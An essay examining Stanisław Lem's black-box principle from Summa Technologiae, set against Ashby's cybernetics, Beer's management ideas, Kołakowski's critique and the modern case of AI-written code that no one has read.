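# Stanisław Lem's black-box principle: building systems their engineers cannot understand

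## Lem, cybernetics and the black box before 1964

Stanisław Lem (1921–2006) was a Polish writer, best known abroad for the novel *Solaris* (1961), who also wrote long speculative essays about science and technology. In *Summa Technologiae*, Lem (1964) predicted that engineers would one day build machines whose inner workings nobody understood, including the engineers, and that these machines would do work ranging from producing goods to curing illness. He called them black boxes, a term he took from cybernetics for a system that people know only by its inputs and outputs. Mathematicians, engineers and physiologists founded cybernetics in the 1940s as the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and societies.

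Lem studied medicine in Lwów and Kraków but, according to his official site, Lem.pl, refused to take his final exams because the army was keeping new graduates as military doctors. He became known for science fiction instead. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Lem, Stanisław*, he published seventeen books in the dozen years after Poland's political thaw of 1956, including *Summa Technologiae*. Its title plays on the *Summa Theologiae*, Thomas Aquinas's medieval compendium of theology. Over eight chapters, Lem asks what a civilisation could build, reasoning from the science of his day to conclusions he admits may be improbable.

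The fourth chapter is "Intelectronics", Lem's coinage for the technology of thinking machines. On page 77 he says it is far more plausible than the preceding chapter, on alien civilisations, because he is now reasoning from known facts. He begins by arguing that the growth of science must stop for want of researchers. The number of scientific journals had doubled every fifteen years since the seventeenth century, and he calculates on page 79 that, at the then-current pace, every inhabitant of the Earth would be a scientist in about fifty years. Later in the chapter he discusses the intelligence amplifier, a proposed machine for raising a person's problem-solving power, and on page 96 he reaches the black box. The page numbers are from Joanna Zylinska's 2013 English translation. She worked from the fourth edition of 1974, according to The New Inquiry's *The Art of Conjecturing*, so some of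 the wording may be later than 1964.

### How Lem came to cybernetics

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field of cybernetics in his book *Cybernetics* (1948), taking the word from the Greek for a helmsman. The field grew partly out of wartime work on anti-aircraft guns. A shell takes time to reach an aeroplane, so the gun has to point at where the aeroplane will be. Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow wanted a mechanism that would correct its own aim.

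Lem first read Wiener's *Cybernetics* in Kraków. From 1948 to 1950 he was a junior research assistant in a seminar on the study of science, which Mieczysław Choynowski ran for assistants at the Jagiellonian University. Choynowski wrote to research institutions in Canada and the United States to ask for books that Polish scholars could not get. Majewski's *Between an Animal and a Machine* (2018) quotes Lem recalling that he read *Cybernetics* slowly, with a dictionary in hand, like Champollion deciphering hieroglyphs. Lem was teaching himself English at the time. He later called his acquaintance with Choynowski crucial to his intellectual development.

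A philosophical dictionary published in Warsaw in 1955 still condemned cybernetics as "a reactionary pseudoscience". Lem recalled that people at a meeting about his novel *The Magellan Nebula* accused him of smuggling the subject in, although he had disguised it under the name "mechaneuristics". Official opinion reversed after 1956, and in 1957 he published *Dialogues*, a philosophical book on cybernetics. He drew heavily on Wiener and the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, whom he read in the original. Polish translations of their books followed only in 1960 and 1961, and Majewski thinks *Dialogues* was bound to find no audience.

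Ziemian (2025), in *Cybernetyczne przygody Stanisława Lema*, reads *Dialogues* as evidence of great faith in the new science of cybernetics. By December 1971, when Lem wrote the preface to its second edition, he was less enthusiastic. He wrote that cybernetics had not united the natural sciences with the humanities, and that the computer had become an indispensable tool but not anybody's equal partner. *Summa Technologiae* appeared between *Dialogues* and that preface. On page 92, Lem defines cybernetics as "a science of achieving goals that cannot be achieved directly" and gives it another hundred or even thousand years to catch up with biological evolution.

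### Feedback, regulator, homeostat, variety

Feedback is a loop in which the effect of a process influences the process itself. An exercise in Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) describes buses that set out evenly spaced until one falls behind. More passengers collect at the stops ahead of it, so it waits longer and falls further behind, while the bus after it finds fewer passengers and catches up. The delay causes more delay, whereas in negative feedback a disturbance acts through the loop to reduce itself, and the system usually settles.

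Negative feedback can also go wrong. If each correction overshoots, the mechanism swings back and forth more and more violently, a fault engineers call hunting. Wiener and Bigelow asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether any illness looked like this, and he named intention tremor, in which a patient's hand shakes as it reaches for something. Ziemian suggests that the exchange mattered to Wiener because it supported the view that one theory could cover both animals and machines.

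A regulator is a device that keeps chosen quantities of another system within limits. A thermostat does this for room temperature by following a rule its maker fixed in advance, turning the heating on below one temperature and off above another.

A homeostat is a regulator that changes its own internal arrangement until balance returns, much as a sleeper in a strange bed turns over until he is comfortable, without knowing why that position works. The word was first the name of a machine that Ashby built in 1948. It had four needles, each influencing the others, and four switches with 25 positions each and a resistor at every position. A relay moved the switches from one position to the next whenever the needles were not stable near the centre, and stopped when they settled there. According to Pickering's *The Science of the Unknowable* (2006), the order of the resistances came from a table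 of random numbers. Ashby had designed every part of the machine but did not choose the combination of resistances on which it settled.

Variety is Ashby's term for the number of distinct states a system can take. A light switch has a variety of two, and a row of three has a variety of eight. The homeostat's four switches had 25 positions each, which allowed 390,625 arrangements. Ashby later used counts of this kind as the basis for the law of requisite variety, a law about successful regulators.

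### Ashby's procedure for a sealed box

Ashby devoted the sixth chapter of his book to the problem of the black box, which arose in electrical engineering. An engineer is given a sealed box with input terminals, to which he may apply any voltage he likes, and output terminals, where he may observe what he can. He has to work out what he can about the contents from these alone. Engineers sometimes faced a real sealed box, as when a secret bombsight had gone wrong and someone had to decide, without opening it, whether to send it back for repair or scrap it. Ashby saw the same problem in a doctor's tests on a patient with brain damage, and in a child who learns to work a door handle without seeing the latch.

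The observer first decides which inputs to vary and which outputs to watch. He then varies the inputs and records the state of both at each step. This requires no skill. Ashby remarks that if the observer knows nothing about the box, he may as well choose his inputs by throwing dice.

Ashby's own example reduces to a box with one switch, which can stand at α or β, and one dial, which can read f, h or j. The record covers sixteen moments, set out here in groups of four for ease of reading. The switch stands in turn at αααα βββα αβαβ βαβα, and at the same moments the dial reads jfff fhhh jfhj fhjf. (His full record begins with a further reading, g, which no handling of the switch can ever bring back.) The observer now sorts the fifteen steps according to what followed what. The reading h with the switch at α occurs three times, and each time the next reading is j. The other combinations turn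 out to be just as regular, so the whole record shrinks to six entries:

| Dial reads now | Next reading, switch at α | Next reading, switch at β |
|---|---|---|
| f | f | h |
| h | j | h |
| j | f | f |

With this table the observer can predict the box's behavior and, within limits, control it, without having opened the box. If he leaves the switch at α, the dial ends at f and stays there. If he leaves it at β, the dial ends at h. He can produce j by waiting for h and turning the switch to α, but he cannot keep the dial there, because j changes to f at either setting.

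If the same combination had led to different readings at different times, Ashby would have offered him two options. He could look for a variable he had missed, as a chemist may find that an erratic reaction becomes regular once he accounts for traces of chloride. Or he could stop predicting single steps and look for regularity in the averages.

The observer cannot learn how the box works inside. Everything he knows comes from rearranging the record, "all that, and nothing more". Suppose one workshop builds a box to this table out of relays, and another puts a clerk inside who keeps the table on a card and moves the dial by hand. Both boxes will give the same readings for every sequence of switchings. In Ashby's terms, the rule identifies the mechanism only "up to an isomorphism". Two machines are isomorphic if relabelling the states of one turns its table into the other's. His physical example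 pairs a heavy wheel, driven through a spring and dragging in a trough of liquid, with an electrical circuit. With suitable component values, the pointer on the circuit copies the pointer on the wheel for any input. Ashby also cites the mathematician Claude Shannon's result that indefinitely many different relay networks can produce any given behaviour.

If the dial can hide part of what is inside the box, the observer cannot tell even how many internal states the box has. For example, two different internal states might both show f. At α the box alternates between them, at β it goes from either one to h, and everything else is as before. The observer still reads f, f, f at α, so his table does not change.

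An observer's description of a box therefore depends on what he can see of it. Ashby imagines two people studying the same machine. The first can see an inner part, and finds that a certain behaviour appears whenever that part is in a certain position and the input has a certain value. The second cannot see the part and can predict the behaviour only by noting what the input was a step earlier, so he concludes that the machine has a memory. The first sees no need for one. Ashby sides with neither, since memory in this sense is partly a relation between a system and its observer. The same is true of opacity, since a system is opaque to a particular person when that person does not or cannot understand how it works. The bombsight was opaque to the engineer in front of it because it was secret and sealed, but that does not imply it was opaque to its designers.

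For Ashby, then, the black box was a way of studying a thing that already exists, such as the patient, the door or the bombsight. The observer accepts the casing "at least temporarily" and asks what he can find out in spite of it. Ashby did think that one could build with black boxes, by connecting the outputs of some to the inputs of others. But the builder must first have studied each box until he has its complete table, and if he also knows the connections he can predict what the whole will do. Lem's machines differ because not even their designer can describe them by such a rule. It is hard to say how much Lem owed to this chapter in particular. On page 93 he credits Ashby with the intelligence amplifier, but on page 97 he calls "black box" simply a term that experts often use.

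### Systems too complex to know fully

The six-entry table makes the method look easier than it is for larger boxes. A box with twenty two-way switches and twenty lamps has about a million switch settings and a million lamp patterns, so its table would have roughly 1.1 trillion entries. An observer who filled in one every second would need some 35,000 years.

Ashby knew that the labour becomes prohibitive for very large systems, so he advised observers to give up trying to know the whole and look for knowledge that is partial but complete within itself. Someone who knows only rules such as "even times odd is even" cannot multiply two numbers, but can always tell whether their product is odd or even. Similarly, an astronomer studying a cluster of 20,000 stars wants to know whether it will contract into a ball or spread into a disc, not the path of each star.

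Stafford Beer, a British management consultant who applied Ashby's ideas to companies, went further than Ashby. In his first book, published in 1959, he described a class of "exceedingly complex systems" that included the brain, the firm and the economy. According to Pickering, Beer held that nobody can know such a system completely, even in principle, because it can still surprise people however much data they collect. This goes beyond Ashby's worry about the labour involved, and size alone would not justify it. A better reason is Ashby's observation that an experiment changes an animal that learns, and no handling of the inputs will return it to its earlier state. A psychologist can use a fresh animal of the same species, but a country has only one economy, which will have changed by the time anyone wants to repeat the test.

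Beer thought such systems could still be managed. He wanted firms to have regulators that, like Ashby's homeostat, respond to surprises as they happen, instead of ever larger stores of information about the past. He cared little what happened inside such a regulator as long as its output kept the firm in balance with its surroundings, and he was willing to look for one among small pond organisms.

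## What Lem claimed about systems nobody understands

Beer was willing to let pond organisms regulate a firm without knowing how they did it. In the part of *Summa Technologiae* headed "The Black Box", which begins on page 96, Lem argues that a whole civilisation could come to depend on devices of that kind. He writes in continuous prose, but the argument breaks down into seven steps:

1. People once understood both the function and the structure of their tools, such as the hammer and the bow.
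2. The division of labour then split up this knowledge, and today no living person understands all the devices that civilisation uses.
3. Society as a whole still understands them, because the partial knowledge of its members adds up to the whole.
4. Cybernetics can, in theory, produce devices whose structure nobody understands.
5. All that matters about such a device is that given inputs lead to the right outputs.
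6. A designer can therefore do his job without knowing the mathematical function that links the inputs to the outputs.
7. Neither he nor anyone else will know how the device does its work, mainly because nobody will need to.

Lem slightly overstates how well people in the past understood their tools. Archers made good bows for thousands of years before anyone had a theory of elasticity. They knew which wood to choose and how to shape it, but not why it sprang back. If that counts as understanding a tool, Lem's future designer is not so different from the bow-maker, although the bow-maker could explain what each part of the bow was for.

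The claim that society holds the complete knowledge is weaker. Lem has in mind a device like a lift, which the passenger does not understand but an engineer somewhere does. An essay in the online magazine Eurozine describes a harder case, the James Gregory Telescope in St Andrews, the largest in Scotland. It is over fifty years old and depends largely on one retired computer scientist, who has studied the successive layers of its technology in his spare time. Apart from his memory, the records of its modifications are fragmentary and scattered, so society understands the telescope only as long as he does. The essay also notes that engineers have left the detailed design of microchips to software since the 1970s, and that nobody tries to check by hand whether several billion components are in the right place.

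Lem says that cybernetics takes the division of knowledge further, but this seems to be a different process. Dividing knowledge among more people gives each a smaller share but does not reduce the total. A device that nobody understands can exist only if someone can build it without first understanding it. Lem argues separately that this is possible, using the examples of the human brain and a man who can jump a ditch without knowing the mechanics of jumping.

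Lem's examples of what a black box might regulate include the production of goods, transport and the cure of an illness. The black boxes of his day were simple enough for an engineer to write down the function connecting input and output, as he could for a thermostat. Lem's future designer will not even have a table like the one Ashby's observer drew up. He will know whether the patients recover, but not which treatment the box would choose for the next patient.

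Lem's claims become more definite. He first says that cybernetics is "theoretically capable" of producing such systems, then that a situation "may arise" in which the engineer does not know the function, and two sentences later that the designer will not know it. He does not estimate how many machines will be like this, or when they will appear.

Lem illustrates the problem with a centipede, which the translator's note on page 379 traces to a children's rhyme by the Polish writer Jan Brzechwa. Someone asks the centipede how it remembers which leg to raise after the eighty-ninth. It thinks about this, finds no answer, can no longer walk and dies of hunger. For Lem the centipede is itself a black box, because it performs its function without knowing how. He adds that the operating principle of a black box is usually quite simple, as in "centipedes walk" or "cats catch mice". These describe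 what the animals do, but not how they do it.

The story shows that a thing can work without knowing how it works. It supports Lem's claim about designers less well, because the centipede did not design its legs and is in the same position as the passenger in the lift. A zoologist could film the animal and work out the order of its steps without harming it. The unhappy ending also suggests that asking is dangerous, but Lem argues on page 97 only that the knowledge is unnecessary.

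### Nobody knows, nobody needs to know, nobody can know

Lem writes on page 97 that the designer will be ignorant "not because it will be impossible to find out but, first of all," because there will be no need. It is easy to confuse three claims here: that nobody knows something, that nobody can find it out, and that nobody needs to know it. The first does not imply either of the others. Nobody knows how many grains of rice are in a particular sack, and nobody needs to, but anyone could count them. Nobody can find out what Julius Caesar dreamt on his tenth birthday. And nobody knows the cause of some diseases, although the patients badly need someone to discover it.

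On page 97 Lem says that nobody will know how the box works, because nobody will need to. On the next page he says that nobody can know in advance what stages society, the brain and the "very large black boxes" that do not yet exist will go through. On page 103, writing about a box that runs a national economy, he goes further: "No one knows its algorithm—and no one can know it." He also says there that, "by definition", nobody knows the inner states of a black box. That would make ignorance part of the term's meaning and leave nothing to explain.

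The most charitable reading is that page 97 is about regulators in general and the later statements are about very complex ones. The words "first of all" allow this reading. At first, people would fail to understand the boxes mainly because they had no need to, but as the boxes became more complex, the main reason would be that understanding them was impossible. Lem probably meant this, but he does not say where the change comes. The reading also fits badly with page 92, where he predicts that people will get to know systems more complex than the brain once they have learned to build them.

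The difference matters in practice. Suppose a hospital uses a box to choose treatments, and some patients die unexpectedly. If nobody has looked inside because there was no need, the hospital now has a reason to look and can pay someone to do it. It may also have to answer for not having looked earlier. If nobody can know how the box works, the hospital can only decide whether to keep using it.

The Eurozine essay loses this distinction. It quotes Lem on the engineer who no longer knows the function, and then on complex systems having no algorithm, but leaves out the sentence between them, which is about necessity. It concludes that, for Lem, systems beyond a certain level of complexity are fundamentally unpredictable. This is a fair account of pages 98 and 103, but it doesn't mention that Lem had first given a different reason.

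Both "need" and "can" are also incomplete. Whether someone needs to know depends on what he wants. Lem partly admits this on page 99, where he says that evolution gave people no insight into their own thinking because such insight was of no use to evolution, and that if people need it for their own purposes, they must gain it themselves. Similarly, the hospital may need only a good recovery rate, while a patient wants to know why the box refused her an operation.

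Lem's sentence on page 97 leaves out a possibility that Norbert Wiener raised in 1960. In an article quoted in the Eurozine essay, Wiener allowed that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they build, eventually. But the machine may act much faster than they can work out what it is doing, so that their criticism comes too late to be useful. Similarly, a driver may understand why he should have braked only after he has hit a wall.

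### Whether complex systems have an algorithm

Lem argues that nobody can know because very complex systems have no algorithm. He uses the word for a repeatable recipe that fixes every step in advance and so allows prediction, a narrower meaning than today's, which covers almost any piece of software. On page 97 he says that an engineer creates a bridge twice, first on paper and then in reality, and that the calculations and drawings are the engineer's algorithm. This algorithm can fail, because the bridge may meet a force greater than any the engineer allowed for. But within such limits, anyone who has the algorithm for a process can predict all its later stages.

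Lem writes that society, the brain and very large black boxes have no such recipe (p. 98). He concedes that each acts in a determined way, so someone could represent its actions in symbols, but he thinks this would not help much. An algorithm must be repeatable, and a society may behave differently when the same situation recurs.

This test is too easy to fail. Even a lamp with a single push-button fails it, because the first press turns the lamp on and the second turns it off. The same action has two different results, although the rule is simple. The lamp's behavior becomes repeatable once "the same situation" includes whether the lamp is already on. Likewise, a society that has lived through one banking crisis remembers it when the next one comes, so it is not in the same situation. Ashby advised an observer who sees the same action produce different results to look for a variable he had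 missed.

Lem says much the same himself in a note on pages 370 and 371. A Martian watches the traffic on Earth and takes it for a purely statistical phenomenon. One day, Mr Smith turns back halfway through his daily drive to work because he has left his briefcase at home, and the Martian puts this down to chance. Lem calls the briefcase a "hidden parameter" and says researchers should reduce statistical regularities to deterministic ones as far as possible. By that rule, he should have written on page 98 that nobody has yet found an algorithm for society, and left open whether there is one.

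Another of Lem's notes, on page 380, contains a better defence of page 98. He says there that no system is really simple. Even in a clock the metal corrodes and weakens and the parts expand and shrink, but someone who only wants to know the time can ignore all that. A complex machine is one in which many such things matter too much to ignore. A country contains millions of Mr Smiths. There might be a rule for its behaviour, but applying it would require finding out where all the briefcases were. This is a good reason to think that nobody will ever know the rule in practice, though it does not show that there is none.

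On page 98 Lem says that complex systems act in a determined way, but by page 103 the box that runs the economy works "in a probabilistic manner". If chance really affects how a box works, even a complete description of its state will not make its behaviour repeatable. But a person can still understand a machine that throws dice. The rule "on a six turn left, otherwise go straight on" fully describes how such a machine works and leaves out only the result of the next throw.

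Conversely, someone can know a machine's rule and still be unable to predict what it will do. A chess program that worked through every possible continuation would follow a short, fixed and repeatable rule. But the Eurozine essay puts the number of possible games at roughly 10¹²⁰, so nobody could follow the program's reasoning with pencil and paper. Lem's definition obscures this distinction because it equates having the recipe with being able to predict the result.

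On page 143 Lem argues more carefully that whether trial-and-error behaviour is "nonalgorithmic", as some writers call it, depends on whether an algorithm means an instruction that stays the same throughout or one that feedback can change while the system carries it out. He imagines a system that follows rigid instructions for a number of steps and then receives a signal to search freely. It tries one move after another until it finds, say, the lowest value of some function, and then returns to the rigid instructions. An algorithm could even be probabilistic throughout, with only a permitted range for each step. He concludes that whether to call such a procedure an algorithm or a heuristic (a rule of thumb for searching) is to some extent arbitrary. He compares this to whether a virus is alive, since people tend to call it dead as a crystal and living once it is inside a bacterium.

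Ashby's homeostat is a simple machine of this kind. Ashby built in the rule it used to search, but not the arrangement at which it stopped. He had no algorithm for the result under the strict definition on page 97, but under the looser one on page 143 the machine had an algorithm, and Ashby knew what it was.

The looser definition somewhat weakens the claim that nobody can know. If a system that rewrites its own instructions still has an algorithm, Lem can no longer say that the algorithm is unknowable because it does not exist. He can still say that nobody will be able to predict the later state of a complex, learning system. (Whether a neural network has an algorithm also depends on the definition.) The looser definition doesn't affect the claim that nobody needs to know, because that claim never depended on the absence of an algorithm.

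### Secrets, lifts and old programs

Most machines that people do not understand are not black boxes in Lem's sense, because someone else understands them. If a company sells a program but keeps the code secret, its customers and competitors cannot read the code, but its own programmers can, and so could outsiders if it leaked. A passenger does not understand a lift because he has never studied lifts, but the engineer who installed it could explain it to him. Lem addresses this second kind of ignorance at the start of his argument, when he says that society knows what the individual does not.

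Old computer programs are harder to tell apart from Lem's black box. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote a chapter on "incomprehensible programs" in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), which the Eurozine essay quotes at length. Teams of programmers had built the giant systems of the time over many years, and by the time a system came into use, most of them had left or moved on to other work. No single person or small team could then understand it any longer. In 1987 Weizenbaum told a German magazine that such systems were the consequence of a history that was no longer available. His example was Globus, a simulation of the world economy written in Berlin, which had about 10,000 lines of code, about a fifth as many as the average iPhone app in 2013.

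Weizenbaum thought this had two serious consequences. People were relying on computers for decisions whose criteria nobody knew any more. And because nobody understood the programs in detail, any substantial change might permanently disable a system, so the systems could only grow.

In Weizenbaum's case, however, somebody wrote every line of code and presumably had some idea what it was for. That knowledge was spread among people who later left or forgot. Better records would have saved much of it, but they would not help Lem's designer, who never knew how his box worked and so has nothing to record.

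Some programmers fall between the bridge engineer and Lem's designer in how well they understand what they build. Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, argued in 1967 that programmers can rarely foresee all the ways in which the parts of a large program will interact, even while they are writing it. When several people work on one program, he thought, it makes no sense to say that it does only what its programmer told it to do, because "There isn't any one programmer." On this view, a team could have all its original members and perfect records, and know the purpose of each part, yet still not know what the whole program would do next.

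### Code that nobody has read

AI models can now write whole programs from a description, which creates a case Lem did not consider. Suppose a model writes a program of 500,000 lines in an ordinary programming language, and an engineer accepts it because it passes its tests. Neither he nor anyone else has read it. The code is not secret, and a competent programmer could understand any line of it. The knowledge of how the program works was not lost when someone left, because no person ever had it.

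This program is a black box by the standard of page 97, because people know it only by its inputs and outputs, and its designer does not know how it works because he has had no need to find out. It illustrates that page better than the centipede does. But it does not meet the standard of page 98, since its instructions were complete before it ran and it will normally carry them out the same way every time. Those instructions are an algorithm in the narrowest sense, stored in a file. So a device can be opaque to everyone, including its maker, without being complex in a way that makes it unknowable.

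One person reading 300 lines an hour would still need nearly 1,700 hours, most of a working year, to read the program, and by Minsky's argument might not be able to predict its behaviour even then. If the engineer has the model rewrite large parts of it every month, the reader will never catch up. People could understand any given version, but only after the engineer had replaced it. This is Wiener's difficulty again, and it can leave people unable to understand in time a program they had simply not needed to understand before, even if the code is no more obscure.

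People may also understand some of the program. If the model has only translated an existing program into another programming language, the people who wrote the original will still know a good deal about its design. Microchips are a partial precedent, since nobody goes through their billions of components either. But people wrote the rules that design software follows to arrange the components, so they can at least explain how a layout comes about.

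Stacewicz writes in *Problem czarnej skrzynki* ("The Problem of the Black Box") that the term "black box" came to mean a system that produces correct or acceptable results and whose contents are in some degree open to inspection. Ashby's engineer could not open the casing, but unread code is open to anyone willing to take the trouble to read it.

### Kołakowski's objection

The black box met resistance soon after the book came out. In a 1965 discussion in the Polish journal *Studia Filozoficzne*, Wacław Mejbaum took such a radical position on it that Lem said he was astonished. Leś reports in *Summa technologiae odnaleziona w przekładzie* (2015) that Lem accused Mejbaum of an almost frontal attack on contemporary cybernetics.

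The philosopher Leszek Kołakowski had already reviewed the book in the literary monthly *Twórczość* in November 1964, under the title "Information and Utopia". Kolwas (2010), in *Kołakowski i Lem*, picks out three of his complaints: that Lem mixed sound information with fantasy until readers could not tell them apart, that he believed every real problem had a technical solution, and that he expected far too much of cybernetics. Kołakowski joked that in Poland a technological dream was a telephone that could reach nearby Pruszków from Warsaw without trouble, or a lift that ran for weeks without breaking down. He called Lem an outstanding ideologist of "scientistic technocracy".

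Kołakowski's more lasting objection concerns what it means to understand something. He assigned explanation to science and reserved understanding, by which he meant interpreting experience in the light of values, for philosophy. Lem's designer lacks knowledge of a mechanism, which is different. An engineer with the complete wiring diagram of a regulator could still fail to understand it in Kołakowski's sense, because the diagram would not show whether it was good that the regulator was running. Kołakowski could therefore accept that a machine may work although nobody knows how.

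Kołakowski does raise a problem for Lem's claim that only the right outputs matter, since someone has to decide which outputs are right. A black box in charge of an economy works from axioms about what it should maintain. Kolwas reports that Kołakowski called these axioms unconditional values, which no experience can correct, and said the same of the scruples that stop people from giving such a box full power. Someone could record the box's inputs and outputs for a century and learn exactly how well it kept prices steady, but not whether steady prices were worth what people gave up for them.

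Lem considered metaphysical systems socially harmful because nobody can test them, and Kołakowski replied that the axioms of the black box are just as untestable. The reply is good, but it limits Lem's argument more than it refutes it. Once people have chosen a goal, they may still be able to judge a device by its results alone. Lem did not think a machine should choose the goal for them, and he went on to reject the idea of a black box that rules society.

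Lem's principle is harder to defend when people care how a result is reached as well as what it is. If a black box decided criminal trials and convicted only the guilty, its verdicts would be right, but a defendant and the judge hearing his appeal would still want to know the grounds for the conviction.

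## How to build a system without designing it

Lem's argument works only if someone can build a device without first understanding it. He takes up this difficulty on pages 93 to 96, just before "The Black Box", and his example is the intelligence amplifier. A crane multiplies the strength of its driver, and an intelligence amplifier would do the same for a person's ability to solve problems. Lem reckons that if it multiplied intelligence as much as industrial machines multiply a worker's strength, the result would be an intelligence quotient of 10,000. (It is hard to say what this would mean, since an IQ score compares a person with other people, and Lem puts the highest human scores at 180 to 190.)

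The builder of such a machine has to make something cleverer than he is. Lem argues that if the builder writes out a plan of action for the machine, the plan will already limit its intelligence. The builder seems to face an impossible task, like lifting himself by his own hair with a hundred-kilo weight tied to his feet.

This view is too pessimistic about what plans can achieve. Programmers lose at chess to programs they wrote, and Ashby published an article in 1952 on whether a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer. But a chess programmer knows the rules and what counts as winning, while Lem's machine is meant for problems that nobody knows how to start solving.

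Lem avoids the paradox by dropping the plan. He says it arises only if the builder must have a mathematical theory of the machine before starting. The builder could instead treat the amplifier as a black box and judge it by its results. Lem admits this may sound like something from the theatre of the absurd.

Lem makes the idea more plausible with an example of two engineers at a ditch. One will not jump until he has measured gravity and the strength of his muscles, and worked out what his limbs and cerebellum will have to do. The other just jumps, and if he lands on the far side, he has solved the problem. His brain has dealt with everything the first man wanted to calculate, but he could not write any of it down. Lem explains that the parts of the brain that produce formulas are not those that control a jump. He wants the amplifier to work like the jumper's nerves, turning inputs into solutions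 without putting anything into words.

The second man's approach looks better partly because a failed jump only gets his feet wet. Bridge builders calculate first because there may be people on the bridge if it fails. The jumper also builds nothing, since he got his legs from evolution and his skill from years of practice. A toddler learning to jump is closer to Lem's engineer, because she starts without the skill, falls often, and keeps the movements that work.

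### Problem solving as selection

Lem took the amplifier from Ashby and cites *An Introduction to Cybernetics* in an endnote. Ashby also wrote a paper about the amplifier, "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier", in the collection *Automata Studies* (1956). A report in TIME's *Science* section compared the machine to a bulldozer's engine and quoted Ashby's remark that "any random sequence, if long enough, will contain all the answers".

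The remark is true but not much help by itself. A machine that prints random digits will eventually print a telephone number you have lost, along with billions of others, and you still need some way to pick out the right one. For Ashby, solving a problem consists of making this selection. He argues that almost any puzzle requires choosing one item from a set, such as the right number out of all the numbers of apples that John might have in his sack. Intelligence tests likewise mainly measure a candidate's "power of appropriate selection". If a talking black box kept giving correct answers to difficult problems, he thought, we could hardly deny that it was behaving intelligently.

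A machine can select an answer that its designer does not know. Ashby describes a machine in which one part produces possibilities and another rejects them until one passes a test. The designer has to provide the test and a source of possibilities.

Ashby argues that every amplifier draws on a supply from somewhere else, so the machine is not getting something for nothing. A crane driver does almost none of the lifting, because the power comes from coal or oil. In Ashby's simplest example, a boy can lift heavy weights because his father does the lifting.

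He gives the example of a water bath whose temperature needs correcting, up or down, 100 times a day, or 36,500 times a year. Suppose that building a thermostat takes the equivalent of 1,000 such decisions. In a year, the builder gets more than 36 correct decisions for every one he made. The rest come from the bath, because the water's temperature determines each correction without anyone having to read it.

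Ashby thought that genes did the same. They produce a brain that can learn, and the brain gets much of its organisation from its surroundings, so an adult can do things that the genes could never have specified in detail. Lem makes a similar point on page 92. An engineer hears about a device with eight trillion elements, built from a formula that fits into a few thousandths of a millimetre, and says that this is impossible. The device is a human being and the formula is in the head of a sperm. (Lem exaggerates here, since half the genes come from the egg, and neither cell would get far without a mother.)

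### What the homeostat did without instructions

The homeostat was a small working selector whose switches changed settings at random until its four needles settled. In one of several trials described in *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) used a single unit and reversed a connection, so that the machine pushed its needle away from the centre instead of towards it. The switch moved on, and the first new setting happened to restore the balance. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before the fourth worked.

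After finishing the machine, Ashby thought of complications he had not designed it for. He used a light glass fibre to join two of the magnets that carried the needles, so that they could only move together. The machine became unstable, changed its settings and came to rest. When he lifted the fibre away, the machine became unstable again, which showed that the new settings depended on it.

Ashby compares this with an automatic pilot. If a mechanic connects the ailerons the wrong way round, an ordinary automatic pilot will answer a slight roll by increasing it, and will go on doing so to the end. A pilot built like the homeostat would also begin by making the roll worse. But once the roll was large enough, it would start changing its settings, and it would stop when it reached one that levelled the plane. (The passengers would have to hope that this did not take long.)

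The method also saves the designer work. Ashby estimated that a designer must correctly adjust at least a thousand quantities to stabilize an ordinary system of a thousand variables, but needs to specify only about six for a system like the homeostat.

Once the needles had settled, though, Ashby could have read the positions of the four switches. A builder who uses selection does not know at first what he has built, but the method does not prevent him from inspecting it afterwards.

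### The law of requisite variety

A machine can only settle on an arrangement available to it. Ashby's law of requisite variety sets the minimum number of different responses a regulator needs, and he derives it from a game. One player chooses a disturbance, shown as a row in the table below. The regulator sees the choice and picks a response, shown as a column. The letter where the row and column meet is the outcome, and the regulator's goal is to make it *a*.

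| Disturbance | Response α | Response β | Response γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

With all three responses, the regulator can always get *a* by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. If γ breaks, the regulator can still get *a* against the first two disturbances, but only *b* or *c* against the third. It can no longer hold the outcome to any single letter.

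No letter occurs twice in any column of this table. Each response can therefore produce a given outcome against only one disturbance, and *c* responses can produce it against at most *c* disturbances. If there are *r* disturbances, the regulator cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below *r*/*c*. With nine disturbances and three responses, for example, it cannot reduce the number below three.

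Ashby usually measures variety by logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

Measured in logarithms to base 2, eight disturbances have a variety of 3 and two responses have a variety of 1. The outcomes then have a variety of at least 2, which means at least four different outcomes. As Ashby puts it, only "variety can destroy variety". The law is about how letters can be arranged in a table, so no new device or material will get round it.

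The law is weaker when one response will do for several disturbances. In one of Ashby's exercises, a butler expects one of three guests. Mr A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs B only gin or brandy, and Mr C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The butler has whisky, gin and sherry, but he needs only the gin and sherry, because sherry suits both men. A tortoise's shell is a more extreme case, since it protects against all sorts of bites and knocks in the same way. If an outcome can occur *k* times in a column, Ashby subtracts a further log *k* from the minimum. A regulator with enough responses may still fail, because it also has to give the right one at the right time.

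Lem puts the law loosely on page 99, where he says that "only a very complex regulator will cope with a very complex system". The law is about how many responses a regulator has, and a regulator can have many responses and still be easy to understand. A hotel receptionist with 500 keys on a board has 500 possible responses to a guest, and anybody can follow how she chooses. Lem is more careful in a note on pages 380 and 381, where he says that a regulator copes with a complex environment through its great variability, and that the complexity of a brain is a necessary evil. The law therefore gives designers a reason to look for machines with very many states, and perhaps to give up specifying the states one by one, but it does not imply that nobody can understand such a machine.

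### Ciliates, ponds and metal threads

Stafford Beer thought that the cheapest way to get enough variety was to find it ready-made. He complained that engineers treat their materials as inert lumps to put together, so they need a blueprint. "We have got to design the damn thing", he wrote, which was just what he did not want to do. Pickering adds that computers were extremely expensive in the 1950s and 1960s, so a regulator made of pond life was less eccentric than it sounds now.

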